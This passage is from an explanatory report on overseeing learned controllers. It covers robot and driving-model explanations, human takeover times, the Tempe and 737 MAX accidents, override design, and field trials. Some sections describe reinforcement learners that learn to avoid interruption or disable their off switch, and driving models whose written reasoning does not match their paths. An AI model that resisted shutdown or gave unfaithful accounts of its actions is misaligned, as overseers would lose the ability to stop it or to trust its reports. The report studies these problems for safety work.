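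The notes are much weaker than the alarms. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about events such as grasping matched MIND's record. But it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, while a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. On the stove task, it was right in 3 of the 8 failures that the team could score. It often confused never grasping the lid with failing to place it, because features for holding the lid fired briefly even when the robot's hand was empty. A note can therefore describe the features accurately and still misidentify the failure.

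### Features that memorise scenes

Swann and colleagues also applied sparse autoencoders to π0.5 and OpenVLA, with less hopeful results. They classed between 89% and 99.6% of features as memorised, meaning tied to particular training runs or scenes rather than to a general event such as a grasp. The team could still interpret 95 of the 120 features they sampled. But a feature that responds only to one office desk will not help explain a failure in a kitchen.

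The share of features that count as memorised or general depends heavily on how Swann and colleagues sorted them. They labelled 30 by hand, left out ambiguous ones, and trained a classifier on statistics such as how many recordings a feature appears in and how often it switches on. They point out that the classifier labels some general features as memorised. One such feature fires when the robot grasps almost any kind of lid, in 116 of the 135 recordings whose instructions mention a lid. The classifier labels it memorised because lids are rare in the data and the feature stays on instead of coming in bursts. Swann and colleagues consider the comparison between datasets more reliable than the absolute share, and more varied training data produced more general features.

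Some general features also steered the simulated robot as expected. Forcing a feature linked to lining up a grasp made the arm hover above the object, and forcing one linked to carrying made it skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. But many features with a clear meaning had little effect or unpredictable effects.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the papers' different results to method. A robot policy divides each image into hundreds of patches and represents the patches, words and planned movements as vectors. Swann and colleagues averaged all these vectors into one per time step, which blurs a signal present in only a few of them. MIND keeps them separate and uses a larger set of features. When Swann and colleagues kept the words separate and averaged only within each image, they found fewer than ten general features per layer, but this method still differed from MIND's.

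The papers also count different things. Swann and colleagues classify every feature, while Ahmed and colleagues look for features that match a list of concepts. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features kept a name from the list at new starting positions in any one set of tasks. That is under 0.4%, close to the 0.45% that Swann and colleagues classed as general. The figures are not directly comparable, because MIND's unnamed features may represent concepts missing from the list, but the papers seem to disagree less than their headline results make it appear.

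MIND's test on an unseen task is also easier than it sounds. Swann and colleagues note that two of the simulated task sets each use one basic scene for all ten tasks, so a name that still fits on a new task in those sets may depend on the scene. Running both methods on the same recordings, with new rooms held out for testing, would give stronger evidence than either paper does.

### Does written reasoning explain the movement?

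Some driving models write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before producing a path. This kind of explanation is the easiest to read and to overrate. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that the text and the path can both come from the same visual features without the path depending on the text. Long reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a driving model's path depends on the reasoning it writes. They let a model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a path from the edited version. Some edits changed the stated decision, for example from steering left to steering right. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, then compared the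 remaining change in the path with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether paths produced from the original text went to the side the text stated.

These are the results for three models on the same set of driving events:

| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of changing the decision | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 1% to 10% | 66 of 74 |
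| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 2% to 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 14% to 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text predicts its path well. On another dataset, the path went to the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. But removing the text moved the path more than reversing its meaning did, so the text is a poor guide to what caused the movement. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the content of its text, but the direction it stated predicted the side no better than chance.

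Blanking every camera is a drastic change, so an effect of 19% is not negligible. The direction test also has a weakness, because it measures only where the path ends. A car that nudges left on a road bending right still ends up on the right, and the published Alpamayo examples are small nudges like this. But the paths for "left" and "right" differed by only 1 cm at the median, so the stated direction still carried almost no information about where the car would end up.

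In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues digitally removed an object named in the model's reasoning, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text consistently no longer mentioned the object, which shows that the text depends on the images. However, the path did not always match the new text. In one Alpamayo-1.5 case, the stated manoeuvre changed from a nudge right to a nudge left, but the path stayed about the same. Accident investigators could use the same test on a recorded scene to find out whether an object affected the path.

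*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered more questions correctly did not predict more accurate paths for the changed scenes. With so few models, the comparison could miss a moderate link, but a fluent answer cannot replace checking the path.

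*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) investigates using a monitor to compare the text with the path while the car drives. This is difficult because the text refers to the scene, as in "stay behind the truck", whereas the path is a list of coordinates, so the monitor has to locate the truck before it can compare them. A mismatch is a useful warning, though agreement would not prove that the text caused the path.

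Developers can also train controllers to give faithful reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a driving planner for accurate paths and for reasoning that a learned judge rates as faithful. A planner trained this way may only learn to write what the judge accepts, so any such judge needs to be checked against tests like the text edits above.

### When an explanation is good enough to act on

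An operator can always respond to an alarm by stopping the robot. An explanation is useful only if it leads the operator to do something else, in which case mistaking one cause for another can do harm. For example, a robot that never grasped a pot's lid can pull its hand back, but one still holding the lid over a hot pot should probably not let go.

How accurate an explanation has to be depends on the consequences of acting on a wrong one. Suppose a full reset takes five minutes, and the fix that the explanation suggests takes one. If a wrong fix only wastes that minute before the reset, trying the suggested fix first saves time on average when the explanation is right more than 20% of the time. If a wrong fix also adds ten minutes of cleanup, the explanation has to be right more than 73% of the time. MIND's notes on OpenVLA were right in 31% of failures, which is accurate enough to justify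 trying the fix in the first case but not in the second.

Before acting on an explanation, the operator therefore needs to know how often such explanations were correct in tests on similar failures, including failures in new scenes. Engineers should also have shown that changing the stated cause changes the command, as a sensitivity test does for a setpoint and steering does for a feature. Where possible, the explanation should include something the operator can check independently, such as whether the hand is empty. If the plant does not allow enough time for all of this, the operator should stop the machine and leave the explanation to the investigators.

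## Can people take over in time?

An operator who decides to stop or steer a machine still needs time to do it. Most measurements of that time come from driving, where an automatic system hands control to someone who may have been reading a message a moment earlier. At 30 m/s, a normal motorway speed, a car covers 150 m in five seconds.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car sounds an alarm because a lorry has stopped in its lane. The driver has to notice the alarm, understand that the lorry is stationary, and decide whether to brake or change lanes. They may then have to put down a phone before they can act. Finally, they have to stabilise the car so that hard braking or a sharp turn does not cause a second accident.

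Researchers usually define takeover time as the time from the alert, or from the event itself, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It therefore leaves out the stabilising step and any time the monitor needed before it raised the alarm. If the monitor takes t₁, the driver takes t₂ and the car then brakes at rate b, the distance needed to stop from speed v is

d = v(t₁ + t₂) + v²/(2b).

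A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s needs 270 m to stop if the monitor takes one second, the driver takes five, and the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s². Braking accounts for only 90 m of that.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows how much certain conditions changed the average takeover time in studies that compared them directly.

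| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else with hands free, compared with no other task | +0.29 s |
| An alert, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert with sound, compared with a light alone | −1.41 s |

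The rows on closed eyes and on sound rest on five or fewer studies each. The first row shows that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can take over from how fast they have reason to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat first. In the study with the slowest takeovers, drivers had a 60-second countdown, so their time of 19.8 seconds is a poor measure of how fast they could have reacted.

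Some of the studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental load reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a short takeover time as a design goal. They favour longer-range sensors, takeover practice for drivers, and a ban on handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, gives the same average and range as Zhang and colleagues, so it is not an independent estimate. It also cites research in which takeover times in real cars differed substantially from those in simulators. That difference matters because only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

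The average also hides the slow responses that cause accidents. Suppose 99 of 100 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and one takes 25. The average is 2.7 seconds, but if the system allows ten seconds, one driver in a hundred takes over too late. If that driver never responded at all, most studies would exclude him and report an average of 2.5 seconds. Real distributions have long tails. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-emergency takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and a car at 30 m/s travels 771 m in the longer time.

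Zhang and colleagues warn against using their figures to set a safe time limit. They summarise two earlier reviews that did suggest limits. According to one, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, ten seconds is adequate. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 300 m in ten seconds, before the brakes come on. Once braking distance is included, its sensors would have to detect a stopped lorry reliably at almost 400 m, which would be difficult.

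### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest situations, when something unusual has happened, with little practice because the machine does the routine work. Otherwise, the operator watches a process in which almost nothing happens, which people do badly after about half an hour. Someone who has only been watching also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training because operators rarely have to intervene.

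Some of the driving results support her. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover, so a lack of recent practice slows drivers down. Zhang and colleagues also estimated that, with other conditions held equal, drivers who did not have to watch the road took 2.15 seconds to take over, compared with 1.62 seconds for drivers who had to monitor the car.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' skill at scanning the instruments and handling the controls was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that automation erodes understanding and decision-making more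 than physical control skills, which would make takeovers harder when the cause of the problem is unclear.

Designers can avoid Bainbridge's pattern by automating the emergency instead of the routine, as the F-16's ground collision avoidance system does. Even where her argument holds, automation may still make a system safer overall, if it prevents more ordinary mistakes than it adds failed takeovers. Her argument does show that engineers cannot assume a human backup will be as reliable as a fresh, practised operator.

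### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

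The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 m/s. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have required more braking than the system's specifications allowed. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking merely to soften a crash, and relied on the operator to act. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

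By a rough calculation, an earlier alert could have given the operator enough time to stop. At 20 m/s, a car travels about 112 m in 5.6 seconds. If the car had alerted the operator as soon as it detected something in the road, and she had taken the average 2.72 seconds to take over, she would have had about 58 m left. Stopping at 5 m/s² takes 40 m. But an unclassified object did not trigger an alert. Once the system recognised the danger, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, a feature called action suppression held back any planned braking for a full second while control passed to the operator. Engineers had added it to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The car travelled 20 m in that second, and few drivers in any study took over within a second.

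The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Investigators judged that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid Herzberg, according to the news report *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*. The NTSB also blamed Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and managers rarely reviewed what the operators did, according to METRO Magazine.

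Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving. That left the operator as the only backup, and she was prone to inattention after weeks of uneventful loops. The NTSB found that disabling Volvo's systems removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made them available during automated driving.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The software involved, MCAS, followed a rule written by engineers, not a learned one. It was designed to push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail if the wing met the air at too steep an angle under certain conditions. The accidents are still relevant to learned controllers because they show what can happen when a design depends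 on a quick and correct human response.

MCAS, the trim function mentioned earlier, used one angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On the Indonesian flight, one sensor read about 21° too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally. The same false reading triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. A message that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display, which this one lacked. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

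Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and respond correctly within seconds, using a procedure they already knew. American investigators who reviewed this assumption in 2019 found that Boeing's simulator tests had activated MCAS without the sensor fault that would cause it, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that the fault would set off. A crew facing a real fault had a much harder task, because they had to notice one slow, intermittent change among several louder warnings.

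The captain of the Indonesian flight countered MCAS more than 20 times with a switch on his control column, but each time MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switch. He overrode individual commands without removing the system's ability to issue more. The day before, another crew on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also cut the power, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. After the motor had power again, MCAS issued another nose-down command.

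In the revised design, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. The last change matters most for override in general, because being able to override an automatic system is of little use if the system can first put the equipment it controls into a state from which a person cannot recover it.

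### Designs for override

In both accidents, a person had to act correctly within seconds. The designs below differ mainly in how far they avoid requiring this.

| Design | What the person has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Notice the danger and press a button | Works only where stopping is safe |
| Graded reduction of authority | Nothing at first | Caution costs performance on every false alarm |
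| Safe default | Nothing | The stop may itself create a hazard |
| Remote assistance | Answer a question while the machine waits | Queues and lost connections |
| Restoration by a person only | Find the cause, then switch automatic control back on | Pressure to restart too soon |

An operator can use an emergency stop without understanding the fault, as long as they notice that something is wrong. It suits a robot arm, and a similar switch let building staff return to the hand-written controller in the cooling trials. But an emergency stop still depends on someone watching, so it would not have helped in Tempe.

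Graded reduction starts earlier and gives the person more time to respond. Suppose a car can reliably see obstacles 150 m ahead and brakes at 5 m/s². If the driver needs five seconds to respond, the car should go no faster than about 21 m/s, because at that speed it travels 150 m while the driver responds and the car brakes to a stop. If a camera shows that the driver is looking at a phone and may need ten seconds, the limit drops to about 13 m/s. The car can slow down without certainty that anything is wrong, and a false alarm only delays the trip.

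A safe default sets a deadline for the human response. If a car travelling at 30 m/s detects a stopped lorry 240 m ahead and needs 90 m to brake, the driver has five seconds to respond before the car brakes by itself. This is the earlier rule about the recoverable set, with time added for the driver. A driver who takes 25 seconds to respond causes an unnecessary stop instead of a collision. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so the default may have to be a slow drive to the hard shoulder, which requires working sensors and steering.

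After a person has overridden the system, only a person should be able to restore automatic control. A gate that blocks a single command can still return control by itself. But a person usually takes over because the gate missed something, and MCAS shows what can happen if the software then resumes on a timer. The rule was not enough on the Ethiopian flight, where restoring power brought back the original fault. The system should therefore also require evidence that the cause is gone before it accepts the command to restart.

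For fast plants, the best combination is probably a safe default that takes effect without human action and a person who decides afterwards whether to resume, since human reaction times are suited to that decision.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

A robotaxi without a driver can request help from a person in an operations centre. In remote assistance, that person answers a question, such as whether the car may cross the line to pass a van, and the car continues to control its own movements. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes the car over the network.

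Delay matters far more for remote driving than for remote assistance. If the video takes 0.25 seconds to reach the operations centre and the command takes as long to return, a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m during transmission alone, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. For a remote assistant, the same half-second is trivial if the car has already stopped. Assistants lose more time understanding an unfamiliar scene from a few camera views, and then to the queue of requests.

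Suppose one assistant serves 40 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and an answer takes a minute on average. Twenty requests arrive each hour, so the assistant is busy a third of the time. If requests arrive at random, about one in three has to wait. If a problem then affects all the cars at once and requests quadruple, each hour brings 80 minutes of work, and the queue grows by 20 cars an hour until the problem ends. Pooling staff in a larger team shortens ordinary waits but does not help when the whole fleet needs more help than the team can give.

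In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, delayed some answers and added to congestion. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event made many cars need human attention at once. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will be short of people in such an event. Most of the public evidence comes from the operators, and average response times would not show whether staff can respond in time because, like average takeover times, they can hide the slowest responses.

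### What a learner learns from being stopped

The overrides discussed so far affect only the plant. If the controller keeps learning during operation, an override also becomes part of its training. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns no reward. Carrying boxes therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended. In a worse case, a robot could learn to disable its off switch.

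Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it comes to behave as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its training formula. Many methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. Q-learning uses

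r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′. A method called Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually came next:

r + γQ(s′, a′).

Suppose a robot moves towards a doorway and gets no reward for that step. At the doorway, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and a person stops the robot half the time. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning values the move at 0.9 × 10 = 9, as if nobody had intervened. Sarsa's targets average 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because half of them use the forced stop's value of 0. If another route is worth 6, a robot trained with Sarsa will take that route and so avoid the person, while one trained with Q-learning will still go to the doorway.

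Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also repair Sarsa with a small change to its update formula. When someone interrupts the robot, the formula uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states and requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. A button that always worked would prevent this, so in the proof the learner sometimes ignores the button, with a probability that falls towards zero. Under one permitted schedule, a learner making one decision per second would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps, or nearly 12 days. Other constants in the formula lower that share but also reduce exploration. No plant operator should accept an emergency stop that the learner can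 ignore, so the result is more useful as evidence about which formulas create a bias than as a design for a safe machine.

The problem disappears if the controller does not learn while it runs. InnoCube's operators, for example, could switch off its policy without affecting what it had learned. The cooling controller, however, was retrained daily. If staff stopped such a controller whenever it tried warmer water, later versions would have few examples of what warmer water does. Orseau and Armstrong note that leaving interrupted periods out of the training data does not solve this, because selecting the data can itself introduce bias.

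*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to other kinds of override, including filters that change a command. It shows that the quantity a method optimises determines how it responds to overrides. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, take overrides into account and so have an incentive to avoid them. In a small simulated world with an off switch, ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa did not.

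Ignoring the possibility of overrides has a drawback, however. In another test, an action gave a small reward but made the learner's later movements unreliable. The two methods that had left the off switch alone took that action, and the two that had disabled the switch avoided it. A method that assumes its future commands will go through unchanged learns neither to resist a person nor to protect its own actuators, which explains both results. For a machine with motors that can overheat, engineers would have to represent the damage as part of the plant's state instead of as a change to the command.

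### Do controllers come to depend on a safety filter?

A learner that does not avoid its safety filter may instead start to rely on it. For example, suppose a spacecraft's controller commands full thrust towards a docking port, and the filter replaces the command with gentle braking. The spacecraft docks safely, and the controller receives the reward. If the training data pair that reward with the controller's own command, training reinforces full thrust, even though the braking made the docking safe.

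In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this by training 880 controllers in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock, the spacecraft had to come within 20 m of another at less than 0.2 m/s, and the filter enforced a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached. They trained each configuration from ten random starting points, then ran every finished controller 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. A large drop in performance without the filter indicates that the controller depends on it.

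These are the success rates for one training method (PPO) and one filter, which simulates a backup controller and switches to it at the last moment:

| Task | Penalty in training when the filter intervened | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
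| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes come to depend on the filter. Dependence varied even between controllers that differed only in their random starting point, so a team cannot infer from someone else's result whether its own controller depends on the filter. Penalizing each intervention made dependence less likely, but in the two-dimensional task it also lowered success with the filter on. Controllers trained in that task with the filter's command recorded in place of their own still did worse without the filter.

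Overall, the controllers that worked most reliably without a filter had trained without one and received a penalty for breaking a limit. This is possible in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. When training must happen on real equipment, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter with a penalty. They got the best results from a filter that uses a recoverable set computed in advance and intervenes only at the set's edge. They attribute this to the wider range of situations the controller can explore.

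*Learning When to Act* (2026) takes a more favourable view of relying on a filter. It trains a controller to choose both its commands and the time until the next one, and keeps the filter as a permanent part of the design. Control of a simulated cart-pole and quadrotor was clearly worse without the filter and its penalty. That comparison does not show whether the filter helped by improving training or by correcting commands after training, so it does not test the controller's dependence on the filter as Hamilton and colleagues did by running theirs with the filter on and off.

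The controller's dependence on the filter does little harm while the filter works. But the two no longer provide separate layers of protection, because a controller that succeeds 34% of the time on its own offers little protection if the filter fails or the filter's model of the plant is wrong. Engineers can check for dependence by running each new version of the controller in a simulator with the filter off, and by counting how often the filter intervenes in normal operation. If the count rises after retraining, the controller has probably begun to rely on the filter for braking.

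## How has oversight worked in real plants, aircraft and vehicles?

Operators of real equipment can rarely switch off a safety filter to test a controller alone, as Hamilton and colleagues did in simulation. There is therefore less evidence from the field than from simulation, and much of it comes from the companies and agencies that ran the systems.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, a learned system began recommending cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators reviewed and carried out the recommendations themselves, but found that this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the best one to the site.

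Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two of them act before a command reaches the equipment. The program drops any action it has low confidence in, and the remaining actions are checked in the cloud against the operators' limits and then on site by the local control system against its own limits. The other six are constant communication between cloud and plant, continuous monitoring for broken limits, automatic failover to a neutral state, a smooth transfer that prevents sudden changes in settings, the old rules as a backup, and a human override that takes priority over the program. Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

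The reported improvement in cooling efficiency, measured against the sites' own past performance, grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Other changes at the sites could account for some of the gain. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the failover acted or how often operators left AI control. They also do not say whether the on-site check had its own sensors. If it did not, any measurement error would have affected both it and the check in the cloud.

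### BCOOLER in two buildings

Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, BCOOLER, grew out of Google's system. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

BCOOLER had to stay within 59 limits on its commands and 24 on sensor readings. It could guarantee the limits on commands, such as a chiller setpoint between 40 and 52 °F (4.4 and 11.1 °C), by discarding any command outside them. Keeping the supply water below 45 °F for the next 15 minutes also depended on the weather and the quality of the predictions, so the team tolerated small violations of the sensor limits.

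By default, the old hand-written controller ran the plant. BCOOLER's commands had no effect until an operator of the building's management system flipped a switch. Even then, the management system could change a command that failed its safety checks. The old controller took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted command. Staff on either side could also switch BCOOLER off, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to restore it.

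The team used hand-written rules instead of the network to decide how many chillers ran. Chillers should not start and stop more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, a controller has to predict whether the others can handle the load for that long. BCOOLER's predictions reached only 15 minutes ahead.

The trials lasted three months at each site. The team alternated the two controllers daily and compared only hours with similar weather and load, so this was a stronger test than Google's comparison with the past. The savings of about 9% and 13% mentioned earlier came partly from running the cooling towers harder to make colder condenser water, which saved more power in the chillers than it added in the towers. BCOOLER also learned to allow for a miscalibrated thermometer. The old controller had been tuned before the trials, so savings at a typical plant might be larger. But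 BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, and the trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so savings over a whole year in a hot climate might be smaller.

BCOOLER stayed within its sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. The old controller broke limits partly because the team had set some of them too tight. A learned controller's violation count is therefore hard to interpret without the same count for the controller it replaced.

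The trials provide less evidence about the safeguards than about energy use. Luo and colleagues mention that they found some bad sensor data only after BCOOLER had been "kicked out", so the old controller did take over again, but they do not say how often. They also left the first two hours after every change of controller out of their results, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's. That is sensible for measuring energy, but a rough handover would show up in those hours. The team retrained BCOOLER every day, so no version ran for longer than a day. Specialists fixed software and adjusted limits throughout, which a building's ordinary staff could not do.

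Few other learned controllers have run in real buildings. Luo and colleagues found that most studies used only simulation, and named three notable exceptions. One controlled a single room, another controlled one floor of an office building, and the third controlled hot-water tanks and heat pumps in 20 houses. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that tests on real equipment are also rare in power systems, and are mostly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. Studies of the power grid itself rely on simulators.

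A more recent review, by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, describes four ways to use reinforcement learning in a building: tuning an existing control loop, replacing the loop, working alongside a model-based controller, or choosing setpoints for loops that are otherwise unchanged. BCOOLER mostly chose setpoints, which makes override easy because the ordinary loops keep running when the learned program stops choosing them.

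### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. In 2023, learned programs flew it in mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, in a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Safety pilots on board had a switch to disengage the program at any time. The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights and that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights.

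Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the 21 flights came before the dogfight phase and that the pilots did not have to take control in those flights either. The programs learned from billions of simulated runs and consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but who won the real dogfights is classified. Nothing in the simulations stopped the programs from overloading the airframe, so the team added structural limits before the live flights.

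The software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. A team can change a controller that quickly only if the protection around it does not depend on the controller's code. But the flights then tested a series of different programs, so their clean records cannot simply be combined. Even for one fixed program, 21 flights would be a small sample. If pilots needed to take over on 13% of flights, about one in twenty runs of 21 flights would still have no takeover.

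At close range, a safety pilot could not have been the main protection. Kohler reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned flight test with faster protections, in which a neural network keeps formation with another aircraft. Runtime assurance prevents collisions, the test aircraft's built-in safety trips provide a second automatic protection, and a safety pilot stands ready to take over. Neither account of the dogfights reports how often such automatic protections acted, so the safety pilot's unused switch does not prove that the programs never came near a limit.

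*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports later flights of a safety filter on the same aircraft. The filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180° turn, and mixes it into the pilot's commands as the aircraft approaches a limit. A number λ sets the mix, from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does. The team completed 14 test points in five flights in September 2024, with the pilot deliberately trying to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. In one test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll across an airspace boundary, but λ stayed close to 1 and the jet flew along the boundary.

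Several limits applied together can leave an aircraft little room to maneuver. An aircraft banked at angle φ needs lift equal to 1/cos φ times its weight to hold its height. In one test, the jet banked to 75°, where holding height takes about 3.9 g, and the limit was 4 g.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits several times by a fraction of a g. The filter limited the commanded g-force rather than the aircraft's actual state, and the aircraft's response lagged behind the command. The researchers accepted this to keep the design simpler.

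A human pilot flew these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related system on top of a neural network controller, but only in a computer simulation of the X-62A.

The learned programs have meanwhile taken on more of the task. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. Tests that ended in April 2026 added a live infrared sensor. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, the aircraft completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights. The program locked onto the target itself, which human operators had done in the dogfights. A mistaken lock can now lead directly to a wrong manoeuvre, so the people on board also have to watch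 the lock. The magazine does not report how many takeovers there were. More elaborate tests should begin in early 2027, after a new radar is installed.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system, has the longest service record of any fallback described here. It recovers by rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. Before it entered service, testers flew 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

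Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it was last updated earlier. Both organisations helped develop the system. DefenceTalk reported an early forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, so it has already saved more people than its supporters expected.

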